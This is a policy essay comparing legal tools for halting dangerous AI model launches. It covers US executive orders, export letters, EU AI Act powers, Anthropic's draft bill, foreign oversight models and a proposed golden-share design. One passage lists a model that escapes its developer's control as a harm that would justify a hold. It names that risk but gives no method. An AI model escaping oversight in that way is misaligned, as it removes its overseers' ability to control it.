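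Governments would also have to decide which companies to include. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would spare small firms a lot of paperwork. But Anthropic also warned that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and an emergency power limited to developers above these thresholds would not cover a small company that had built one. A legislature could set a high threshold for routine duties but apply emergency powers to any developer.

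### What Washington did in June 2026

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. According to PBS, he had called off signing an earlier version on May 21 because he disliked the text, and the 30 days are fewer than some in the industry expected. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes a process that includes classified testing of the models' hacking abilities. Taking part is optional, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly says it does not create any mandatory licensing or preclearance. If officials found during those 30 days that a model could help someone attack a power grid, the order would give them no way to stop the launch.

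Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (quoted by King & Spalding). His criticism is fair about the order's legal force, but it undervalues the information the order could produce. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) advised developers that participation might become an industry norm. If it did, a company that declined a review would attract attention.

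The order gave agencies up to 60 days to set up the system. The government did not wait that long.

#### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter, withdrew the requirement 18 days later, on June 30 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

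The government imposed this safety hold without owning any shares, and the hold took effect faster than any of the shareholder votes in the CBS dispute. The government also followed very little procedure. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes a secret letter that arrived without warning. The regulation the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military uses Commerce feared. It became public four days later because Bloomberg published it. Export control law exempts such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on consultation, hearings and judicial review, so to challenge the letter, the company would have had to rely on the Constitution or argue that Commerce had acted entirely outside its powers.

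The second argument was good. Export rules apply to the "release" of technology, and someone who asks Fable a question never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign laboratories send models huge numbers of questions and train their own systems on the answers, but the export rules do not usually treat the possibility of copying as a release. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and Commerce ended the requirement a week later.

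#### The request to OpenAI

On June 25, while the restriction on Anthropic was still in force, Axios reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. The offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reported that both sides considered the model about as capable as Mythos, and that OpenAI agreed to the request.

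OpenAI announced on June 26 that customers would need government clearance to use GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). The company made clear that it disliked launching this way. The administration lifted the limits on July 8, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after announcing the restriction. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and praised the officials' technical skill (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

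If those changes made the model safer, the request achieved roughly what supporters hope for from a government director: a short delay, some expert discussion and a better product. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, because neither side published a list of the changes or the evidence behind the request. The government also did not accept that it had made a decision, which would make a refusal hard for a company to appeal. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI approval, saying that OpenAI had never needed any.

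OpenAI could legally have said no, but it had just watched the government take a rival's best models off the market with one letter. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* observed that cooperation in these weeks did not seem very voluntary. The newsletter Hyperdimensional similarly wrote that everything in the administration's written policy suggested Anthropic could release Fable without asking, while common sense suggested the opposite. Informal pressure works best when the officials applying it also have a formal power they could use, and that power need not come from owning shares.

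### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has gone furthest in writing such powers into law. Its AI Act of 2024 puts the European Commission, the EU's executive, in charge of enforcing its rules for general-purpose models, and since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to do so with fines.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must test them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a danger, it can examine the model itself, including the source code, or appoint outside experts to do so. It can then require the developer to comply with the Act, add safeguards, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses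 can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Each of these steps has a procedure. Before demanding a measure, the Commission may open a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Act also applies the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how to challenge it. It must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it decides. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Before it imposes a fine, it must share its preliminary findings. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce the fine.

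Ten working days is two weeks, so the ordinary procedure would be too slow for a launch nine days away. The urgent version could be quick enough if the Commission knew of the danger in time, which is doubtful. The Act does not require permission before a launch, and it exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. A developer could therefore use a dangerous model internally for months before the Commission had any clear power over it. The Commission can also stop OpenAI from selling a model only in Europe. OpenAI could go on selling it in the United States, and a pathogen made there with the model's help could still spread to Europe.

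The European Commission can regulate every developer that sells in Europe, whether American, Chinese or French, while a shareholder can influence only the company it holds shares in.

### Going to court first

Anthropic wanted Washington to have a power of this kind, at least in principle. In the framework it published in June with its policy on the AI exponential, the company called for legal authority to block dangerous deployments. After the export letter, it repeated that the process for blocking them should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that would write this authority into law.

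Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Independent evaluators, whom developers could choose and pay, would check the models and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours.

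The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. A sensible judge would consider it anyway, but a developer's lawyers would certainly point out that Congress had listed only the harms of blocking the model.

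The standard also leaves open how likely the harm must be. In the earlier example, a model has a 1 percent chance of enabling an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, ten times the draft's threshold, but a judge could easily decide that an attack that unlikely is not imminent.

Timing would be another problem. In the earlier example of a launch in 72 hours, an evaluator who discovered the danger could wait until launch to report it and still meet the draft's deadline. Commerce would then have to prepare its case while customers were using the model. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, so the court need not take long if the final bill leaves that power intact.

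Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft bill's approach by comparing it to existing law on urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He said the power to halt a model is substantial enough that courts should guard it against abuse (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz thinks workplace law is the wrong comparison, because a factory accident does limited damage while a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, in a formal process that the company could quickly challenge.

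The disagreement is about whether the company or the government must go to court. In a mine, the inspector's order binds immediately and the company has to seek a hearing. In a factory, and under Anthropic's draft, the government has to go to a judge. If officials learn of a danger nine days before a launch, the difference may be small, since a judge could rule before anyone uses the model. It matters more once the model is on sale. With the invented figures from the earlier example of a 180-day hold, leaving the model on the market during five days of argument would add about $83 million in expected harm, while taking it down would add $37.5 million in the expected cost of wrongful holds. Mowshowitz has the better case on those numbers, though a smaller danger would reverse the result.

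Anthropic has an obvious reason to prefer judges. By October it had spent most of the year in disputes with an administration that had shut off its models with a letter and labeled it a security risk. Mowshowitz accepts that such abuse is a real threat. But the draft might not prevent another shutdown like the one in June. Stanciuc reports that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino wrote that it would not replace export controls. If Cimino is right, an official who wanted to act quickly could still bypass the court and shut off a model by letter.

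Critics also prefer the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, because it sets standards for evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That would damage the procedure, because a court can act only on a danger that somebody has reported. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the language on state laws and says it is open to changing the standard for blocking a model.

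### How the tools compare

The table ranks seven tools from 1 (best) to 7. The tool ranked best for procedure gives affected people the most notice, reasons, participation and review. The ranks assume that the government already holds the power each tool requires, including the golden share. The voluntary review is not in the table because it gives officials information but no means of stopping anything.

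| Tool | Speed | Legal force | Reach | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | 1: hours | 7: none | 6: companies that need official goodwill | 7: none |
| Golden share that covers launches | 1: hours | 5: a court can enforce the charter | 7: only companies that issued one | 6: whatever the charter requires |
| Export-control letter | 1: hours | 4: criminal penalties, but doubtful authority over online access | 5: foreign users of American models | 5: written notice, little court review |
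| Emergency order under a new statute | 1: hours | 1: binding at once | 3: any company the statute covers | 4: written grounds and a later hearing |
| Court order under Anthropic's draft | 5: days | 1: binding at once | 3: any company the statute covers | 2: evidence before a judge |
| European Commission demand | 6: days if urgent, otherwise weeks | 6: large fines | 2: every developer selling in the EU | 3: grounds, a hearing and court review |
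| Notice-and-comment rule | 7: a year or more | 1: binding once final | 1: the whole industry | 1: all four elements |

Some of these ranks are close. The Commission ranks below a golden share on legal force because a developer that expected enormous profits might pay a European fine and carry on, though few companies would defy the Commission. The export letter ranks above the golden share on procedure only because it must be in writing and cite some legal authority.

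A golden share is no faster than an emergency order. Ownership looks faster than regulation because its supporters compare an owner who already has the shares with a regulator who has yet to write the rules. But Congress would have to pass a law to create either power, and a statute on emergency orders, unlike the Sanders bill, would not require taking half of a company. If lawmakers are willing to act at all, speed alone gives them little reason to choose ownership.

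Ownership still has an advantage when a danger is real but does not fit a legal definition. The model in the earlier example, which talks sick users out of seeing a doctor, is unlikely to meet a test written for pathogens and cyberattacks, and a regulator might spend two years making a rule about medical advice. A government that controlled the board could have the company fix the model within a month. It could also have the company hire more safety staff, cancel a risky training run, or stop using an unreleased model for its own research, all without having to prove an emergency.

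A controlling owner can do these things because it does not have to prove anything, and critics object to ownership for the same reason. But a government can also act this way without a controlling stake. Lutnick phoned US Steel when the government held a golden share, and the White House asked OpenAI for a delay when it held no shares. Both companies complied without a hearing or a published decision. The two methods differ when a company refuses. OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 on schedule and left the government to find a law against it, while a company that had granted a veto over its launches would have had to persuade a court that the veto did not apply.

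## Can ownership decisions carry administrative duties and stay fast?

A government could hold a veto over an AI company's launches and still have to explain each veto. This hybrid design keeps the owner's powers but attaches duties to them, such as written reasons, publication, time limits or review. No country is known to have built one for AI safety, but governments have attached some of these duties to state companies, nuclear weapons sites, public spending and company boards.

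### Written directions in New Zealand

Two ministers hold the shares in each of New Zealand's state enterprises. Under section 13 of New Zealand Legislation's *State-Owned Enterprises Act 1986* (1986), they can set the dividend and tell the board in writing what to put in the company's statement of corporate intent. This annual document includes the company's objectives and the nature and scope of its activities. The ministers must consult the board first, and the board must then comply. Within 12 sitting days, the responsible minister must lay a copy of the direction before Parliament.

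These duties need not slow a direction much. The Act sets no minimum period for consultation, and Parliament gets a copy of the direction only after it is given. Parliament usually sits three days a week, so 12 sitting days take about four weeks, or longer over a recess.

The power covers the company's plans, while section 5 leaves daily decisions to the board. Ministers could use section 13 to tell a state AI company to drop a whole class of models from its planned activities, but they would struggle to use it to postpone one launch. Section 7 requires ministers to sign an agreement and pay if they want a company to provide goods or services it would not otherwise offer. Political favors then appear in the budget, where Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny thought they were hardest to defend.

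In one recorded use, following a June 1995 memorandum, ministers directed the Electricity Corporation to change what its statement said about its objectives, activities and accounting. They revoked the direction from April 1, 1999, in a notice that also divided the corporation's power stations among three new companies (New Zealand Gazette's *Electricity Industry Restructuring Directions*). They relied on a separate 1998 statute for the division.

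New Zealand does not extend this power to listed companies that the Crown owns jointly with private investors. The Crown must keep at least 51 percent of each, but DPMC's *General principles*, part of the country's manual for ministers, states that ministers have no formal power to issue directions to these companies. An AI company with outside shareholders would look more like one of them than like a state enterprise.

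Courts in New Zealand can examine why ministers failed to act. In 2014 Landcorp, the state farming company, agreed to sell a farm to the highest bidder. According to the law firm Buddle Findlay, officials had advised Landcorp that the land was not needed to settle any Māori claim, because they wrongly believed that every group in the area had already settled. Ministers had intervened in the tender for one group, Ngāti Mākino, but refused to do so for another, Ngāti Whakahemo. In June 2016 the Supreme Court declared their refusal "a wrongful exercise of a public power" because it rested on a mistake (Courts of New Zealand's *Mita Michael Ririnui v Landcorp Farming Limited and The Attorney-General*). The declaration came more than two years after the decision to sell, and the court lifted its order blocking the sale. Peter Watts, a law professor at Auckland, noted on the University of Oxford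 Faculty of Law blogs that all the judges agreed the Crown had no duty to use its powers as a shareholder so late in the process.

Ministers can also press public bodies through informal conversations. Parliament receives no record of these, although it does receive the formal directions. Edwards (2025) reported in *Minister badgers under-performing Crown assets to be profitable* that Simeon Brown, the minister for state enterprises, was unapologetic about pressing those enterprises for better results. For statutory Crown entities, a different group of public bodies, the Public Service Commission's *Guide for Ministers Statutory Crown Entities performance levers* lists a "no surprises" policy among the tools available to ministers.

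### Answering a safety board

The US Energy Department owns the sites where contractors build and maintain nuclear weapons, so it is responsible for both production and safety. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the department from outside. The board has about 110 staff for roughly 100 facilities and no power to issue rules or penalties, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Its influence depends on the department's duty to respond to it.

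Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), the board sends the energy secretary a draft recommendation and allows 30 days for comments. It then publishes the final version, and the secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing, or 90 if the board agrees to an extension. After a rejection, the board reaffirms or revises its advice, and the secretary has another 30 days to publish a final decision with reasons and report to Congress. Rejecting a recommendation can therefore take up to 105 days, or 150 with the extension, plus any time the board takes to finalize and reconsider its advice.

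For an imminent or severe threat, the board also sends its recommendation to the president, who decides. The board must promptly publish the recommendation, and the president must promptly give congressional committees the reasons for the decision. Neither duty requires releasing classified information.

An official who rejects safety advice has to explain that choice twice, the second time to Congress. This partly answers Bagley's complaint that procedure favors inaction, because here the extra paperwork falls on the official who declines to act.

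The board's record is less encouraging than its statute. As of September 2025, it had made no recommendation since January 2024, when it found that Los Alamos National Laboratory had not analyzed accidents such as a truck carrying radioactive material driving off a cliff. A public answer also doesn't guarantee change. Lee complained in *Report to Congress* that the department had still not delivered what it promised in response to a 2020 recommendation on nuclear safety requirements.

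Patricia Lee signed that report alone because she was the board's only remaining member. The board should have five members and needs three for a quorum, which it lost in January 2025. GAO found that after a year without a quorum, the board can offer little more than non-binding advice. Lee became the only member in October 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). By then, President Trump had nominated nobody to the board since returning to office (Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40*).

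In an April 2026 letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, 2026) said its staff continued their oversight during a lapse in government funding, when the Department of Energy sent most of its nuclear security workforce home while contractors kept working. But *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that Lee told Congress that summer that the department had denied the board unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases. The law entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access" but sets no penalty for refusing it.

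### British letters and a Dutch court

In Britain, the top civil servant in each department answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the official considers improper, unworkable or poor value, the official must ask for a written direction to proceed. The minister can give one immediately, and the official must then carry it out but is no longer responsible for the choice. The department normally publishes the request and the direction, and the public auditor receives copies.

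Ministers have already used this procedure for a purchase of shares. In June 2020 Sam Beckett, the acting head of Britain's business department, warned that the government could lose everything it invested in OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite company. Alok Sharma, the business secretary, directed the department to go ahead with a $500 million investment, and the department published the letters the next month. Priti Patel, the home secretary, also used this procedure in April 2022. Matthew Rycroft of the Home Office wrote that he lacked evidence that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter enough people to justify the cost. Patel directed him to proceed, and the letters became public within days.

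The letters stopped neither plan, since the minister always makes the final decision. But they are unusually specific for official documents, probably because one named person has to explain a disagreement with another. An American safety official could use the same procedure if the White House demanded a hold without evidence or an end to a justified one.

A Dutch court, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, can act as quickly as an owner. It can suspend a company's directors at once if it has well-founded reasons to doubt how they are running the company, and decide later whether to order an investigation. Shareholders with large enough stakes, unions and the company itself can apply. The advocate general, a public lawyer, can also apply in the public interest, so the state doesn't need to own shares to apply.

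On October 1, 2025, executives at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, asked the court to intervene against their chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The court suspended him the same day, held a hearing five days later, and confirmed the suspension on October 7. It also gave an independent director a deciding vote and put almost all the shares under an administrator. The court took four months, until February 2026, to decide that the evidence justified a full investigation and order one.

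The Dutch economy minister had separately restricted Nexperia on September 30, using a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods. China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese factory, and carmakers soon ran short of chips. The minister suspended his order in November, but the Dutch headquarters and the factory remained split. Similarly, even if a government can lift a hold on an AI model in a day, the effects of how customers and foreign governments responded could persist.

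### American proposals

After the 2008 bailouts, Shahabian proposed judicial review as the remedy. Rasmussen and Skeel (2017), in *Governmental Intervention in an Economic Crisis*, suggested judging each intervention by how visible it is. They would let the government force out a chief executive, which everyone can see, but not interfere in a company's operations, which the public is much less likely to notice.

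A safety hold interferes in operations, so Rasmussen and Skeel's rule would forbid it. But they object to hidden control, and publishing the direction would answer much of that objection. They also wanted narrow judicial review that avoids interfering during the crisis, with judges pointing out departures from the law even when they award nothing. That review would come too late for a company whose model is off the market for 180 days.

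Another idea was to take the government's bailout shares away from politicians and put them into trusts run by independent trustees. Verret (2010), in *The Bailout Through a Public Choice Lens*, discusses a 2009 bill that would have done this, but it did not pass. Verret criticized a rival plan by the law professor Emma Coleman Jordan, which called for "public directors" who would answer directly to the government.

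For AI safety, the government could divide its ownership rights. A trust or fund manager would hold the ordinary shares and collect the dividends, while a separate safety official would hold only the veto over launches and so have no portfolio to protect. The president could still pressure both of them, so Kahan and Rock's doubts about trusts would still apply.

Congress could also attach duties to every federal stake at once. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense, was due for renewal by September 30, 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, Congress was considering an amendment that would formally let the president take equity stakes. The article, by a former Pentagon official, urged Congress to define when a stake serves national security, outlaw conflicts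 of interest and prevent patronage.

Those conditions cover which companies the government buys into, not how it votes its shares afterwards. A duty to publish directions could go in the same bill. But the administration has also justified its stakes under the Chips Act and other laws, so a condition in the Defense Production Act alone would not cover some of them, including the one in Intel. Intel shareholders have sued the company's board and the government, arguing that officials had no right to demand equity in return for grants. A statute covering all federal stakes could settle whether officials may do so in future deals, and could also add the duties.

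### One possible design

The following design is an illustration. Its deadlines and its time estimates for each step are invented, and nobody has tested the design as a whole.

Congress could give a safety official a golden share in each large AI developer. The share would let the official veto a model's public release, its sale to selected customers, the publication of its weights, and its use inside the company beyond a small test team. The official could also withdraw a model already in use. A fund manager would hold any ordinary shares and have no authority over the official. The statute would make each written direction from the official a final agency action, so that a court could review it, and would protect directors who obey it.

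The official publishes the triggers for a hold in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, designed a similar system for a hypothetical government AI laboratory. The laboratory's technical teams would report to their leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The threshold for reporting would be lower than for a pause, so leaders would hear of a danger before they had to act on it.

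Published triggers reduce some of the flexibility that makes government ownership attractive. The model whose answers dissuade sick users from seeing a doctor would probably not meet any of them. The official can therefore also issue a direction when no trigger is met, but it lapses on day 10 unless the reviewer approves it.

| Duty | Deadline | Delay before the hold starts | Time it takes otherwise |
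|---|---|---|---|
| Published triggers | Before any hold | None | Months to write, then regular updates |
| Written direction | Hour 0 | About two hours | None |
| Public reasons and confidential annex | Day 3 | None | Two or three days of staff work |
| Independent review | Day 10 | None | About a week for experts on both sides |
| Comments from affected parties | Day 45 | None | Several weeks of reading and testing |
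| Expiry unless renewed | Day 180 | None | About a month to prepare a new case |

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in nine days. On Monday morning its testers find that people with no training in biology can use the model to complete a harmless exercise that resembles making a pathogen. This meets a trigger, and the company reports it. The safety official phones the engineers to check that nobody has misread the result, then emails a two-page direction that identifies the model, the trigger and the forbidden uses. The hold binds the company when the email arrives, at hour 0. The check and the drafting took two hours, the only delay the duties add before the hold.

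By day 3 the official publishes a one-page explanation identifying the model, the type of danger, the trigger the model met, and what the company would have to show to end the hold. The test results go into a confidential annex for the company, the reviewer and a few members of Congress. A publicly traded company should announce the hold itself on the first day, because otherwise insiders could sell their shares before the public knew.

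The reviewer is a federal judge with a security clearance, advised by two court-appointed scientists. The judge asks whether the official had a reasonable basis for the hold and whether a narrower one would be enough. By day 10, the judge upholds the ban on general release but lets a hospital chain use the model for record-keeping on the company's own servers. The earlier cost example, which used invented figures, also favored acting at once with a review after 10 days.

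Customers, rivals and outside scientists have until day 45 to comment. A rival developer argues that the exercise was much easier than making a real pathogen. The official's staff repeat the test with a harder exercise, and the model still helps people complete it. The company finishes its repairs on day 80, the new version passes, and the official lifts the hold on day 85. The model comes out 76 days late. If the repairs had failed, the hold would have expired on day 180 unless the official issued a new direction with current evidence. The judge would have reviewed that direction too.

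If a model meets a trigger and no hold follows, the official must publish the reasons within the same three days. The energy secretary must likewise publish reasons for rejecting a safety recommendation. Without this duty, an official could avoid work and lawsuits by doing nothing.

With all these duties attached, the golden share closely resembles an emergency order under a new statute. The main differences are that the veto is in the company's charter and that the official can act briefly on a danger the triggers don't cover. Congress could also give a regulator that power to act briefly.

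### Delay, stock phrases and secrecy

Procedures tend to grow. The nuclear safety board could send its recommendations to the energy secretary without a draft until Congress added the 30-day draft stage in 2013. A similar amendment that let AI companies comment before a hold took effect would destroy the design's main advantage. But as long as the other duties come after the hold, longer paperwork would not delay the hold itself, only the answer the company is waiting for.

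The official may also delay the direction while building a perfect file for the judge. A modest standard of review would help. The judge should ask whether the evidence available at hour 0 gave a reasonable basis for acting, and use later evidence only to decide whether the hold should continue.

If the official fails to deliver the reasons or the annex by day 3, the hold should lapse after a day's warning. A clerical failure could then release a dangerous model, but an official who can send one email about pathogens can presumably send a second before the hold lapses. If the judge is late, the hold should continue for up to five more days, so that the company cannot end it simply by making the case complicated.

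Written reasons can turn into stock phrases. An official could cite "serious risks to public safety and national security" every time, and readers would learn nothing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) warns that organizations often adopt procedures that look respectable but don't affect what they do. It proposes that organizations record, before each important AI decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided, and that they count how many decisions changed after a challenge. If a safety official issued 20 holds and changed none of them after review or comments, that would justify a closer look, though it wouldn't prove that any hold was wrong.

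The design could also borrow from the British letters by publishing the company's objection next to the official's reasons, since a vague explanation looks worse beside a specific complaint. The objection would have to leave out dangerous details. Some companies would prefer not to quarrel with the government in public, so they should have the right to publish an objection but not be required to.

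Secrecy is harder to limit, because evidence that a model helps people make pathogens could help someone make one. The annex might therefore contain almost everything of interest. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a record's existence should never be secret, even when its content is, and that whoever withholds something should give a reason and a time limit. The judge could check those reasons at the day-10 review.

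Outsiders would still have to trust the judge, and the judge would need to get the evidence. The nuclear safety board had a clear statutory right to its evidence but could not get all of it. The AI design has a stronger remedy because a hold without an annex lapses, but this works only against an official who wants to keep the hold. An official who has decided not to act might be happy to withhold the evidence, so the judge also needs the power to demand it.

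### Who can dismiss the safety official?

A president who disliked a hold could dismiss the official who imposed it. Congress could try to prevent this by allowing dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. But the Supreme Court held in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that the president must be free to dismiss the sole head of an agency with significant executive power, and it applied the same rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency in *Collins v. Yellen*. A single official with a veto over AI launches would probably have no more protection than the heads of those agencies.

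A 1935 precedent gave commissions with several members stronger protection against dismissal, and *Trump v. Slaughter* challenged it. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without citing any of the causes the law requires. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case, and at the December hearing most of the justices seemed inclined to support him. The commission in the Sanders bill relies on almost the same wording as the law meant to protect Slaughter, so building a safety system on that wording would be risky.

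A duty to explain dismissals would be even weaker. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

A president can disable a review body without dismissing anyone by leaving its positions empty, as happened with the nuclear safety board. If a special panel reviewed AI holds, an administration could disable it in the same way. The design therefore uses a federal judge, whom the president cannot dismiss, and any other judge in the district can take over if that judge is unavailable. A career deputy should also hold the veto whenever the official's position is vacant.

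The remaining possibility is to let the president overrule the official only through a signed and published direction. This follows the British procedure and the nuclear board's route for imminent threats. It would not stop a president determined to release a dangerous model, but the public would know who had made the choice. The official could also refuse to lift a hold without such a direction. A president might respond by appointing someone more obedient, but that would take longer and attract more attention than giving an order by phone.

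### Phone calls

Officials can avoid every duty in this design by calling the company instead of writing to it, as Lutnick did over the Granite City plant. One remedy is a rule that only written directions bind the company. A chief executive who received a call could then ask for the direction in writing. Without one, the directors could not defend a postponement by claiming that the government had ordered it.

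The rule would have little effect on a frightened board, which could postpone the launch, call the delay its own business judgment, and probably win any lawsuit from investors. New Zealand already requires written directions for certain decisions, but its ministers still press companies informally.

A contact log would at least require both the company and the government to record, within two business days, any conversation about delaying, restricting or allowing a launch, including who called and what they asked for. Similarly, in many Federal Communications Commission proceedings, people who lobby the agency in person must file a summary, usually within two business days. The AI log could go to the judge immediately and to the public after 30 days, with dangerous technical details removed.

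The log should cover the White House and Congress as well as the safety official. Verret describes how Montana's members of Congress pressed General Motors to restore a contract with a palladium mine in their state after the company found a cheaper supplier abroad. A log limited to the office that held the government's shares would not have included those calls.

Requiring entries from both sides makes a false log riskier, because one side's entry can reveal what the other left out. The requirement doesn't help if both sides prefer to say nothing. Officials can use private phones or drop a hint at dinner, and a company that hopes for a government contract has little reason to report these contacts. Penalties for missing entries and protection for employees who reveal them would expose some of these cases.

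Government testers and company engineers, who may speak several times a day, would also speak less freely if every question were logged and made public. The rules could exempt technical conversations that contain no request about a launch, but officials would then be tempted to make their requests sound technical, for example by asking whether the company had "considered more testing".

Even an incomplete log could help a company that resisted, by giving courts the kind of evidence about private threats that Trump and Hegseth's public announcements gave Judge Lin. If a log had existed in June 2026, OpenAI would probably still have agreed to limit GPT-5.6. But the log would have recorded which officials asked, when, and for what, and made it harder for the White House to suggest afterwards that OpenAI had never needed its approval.
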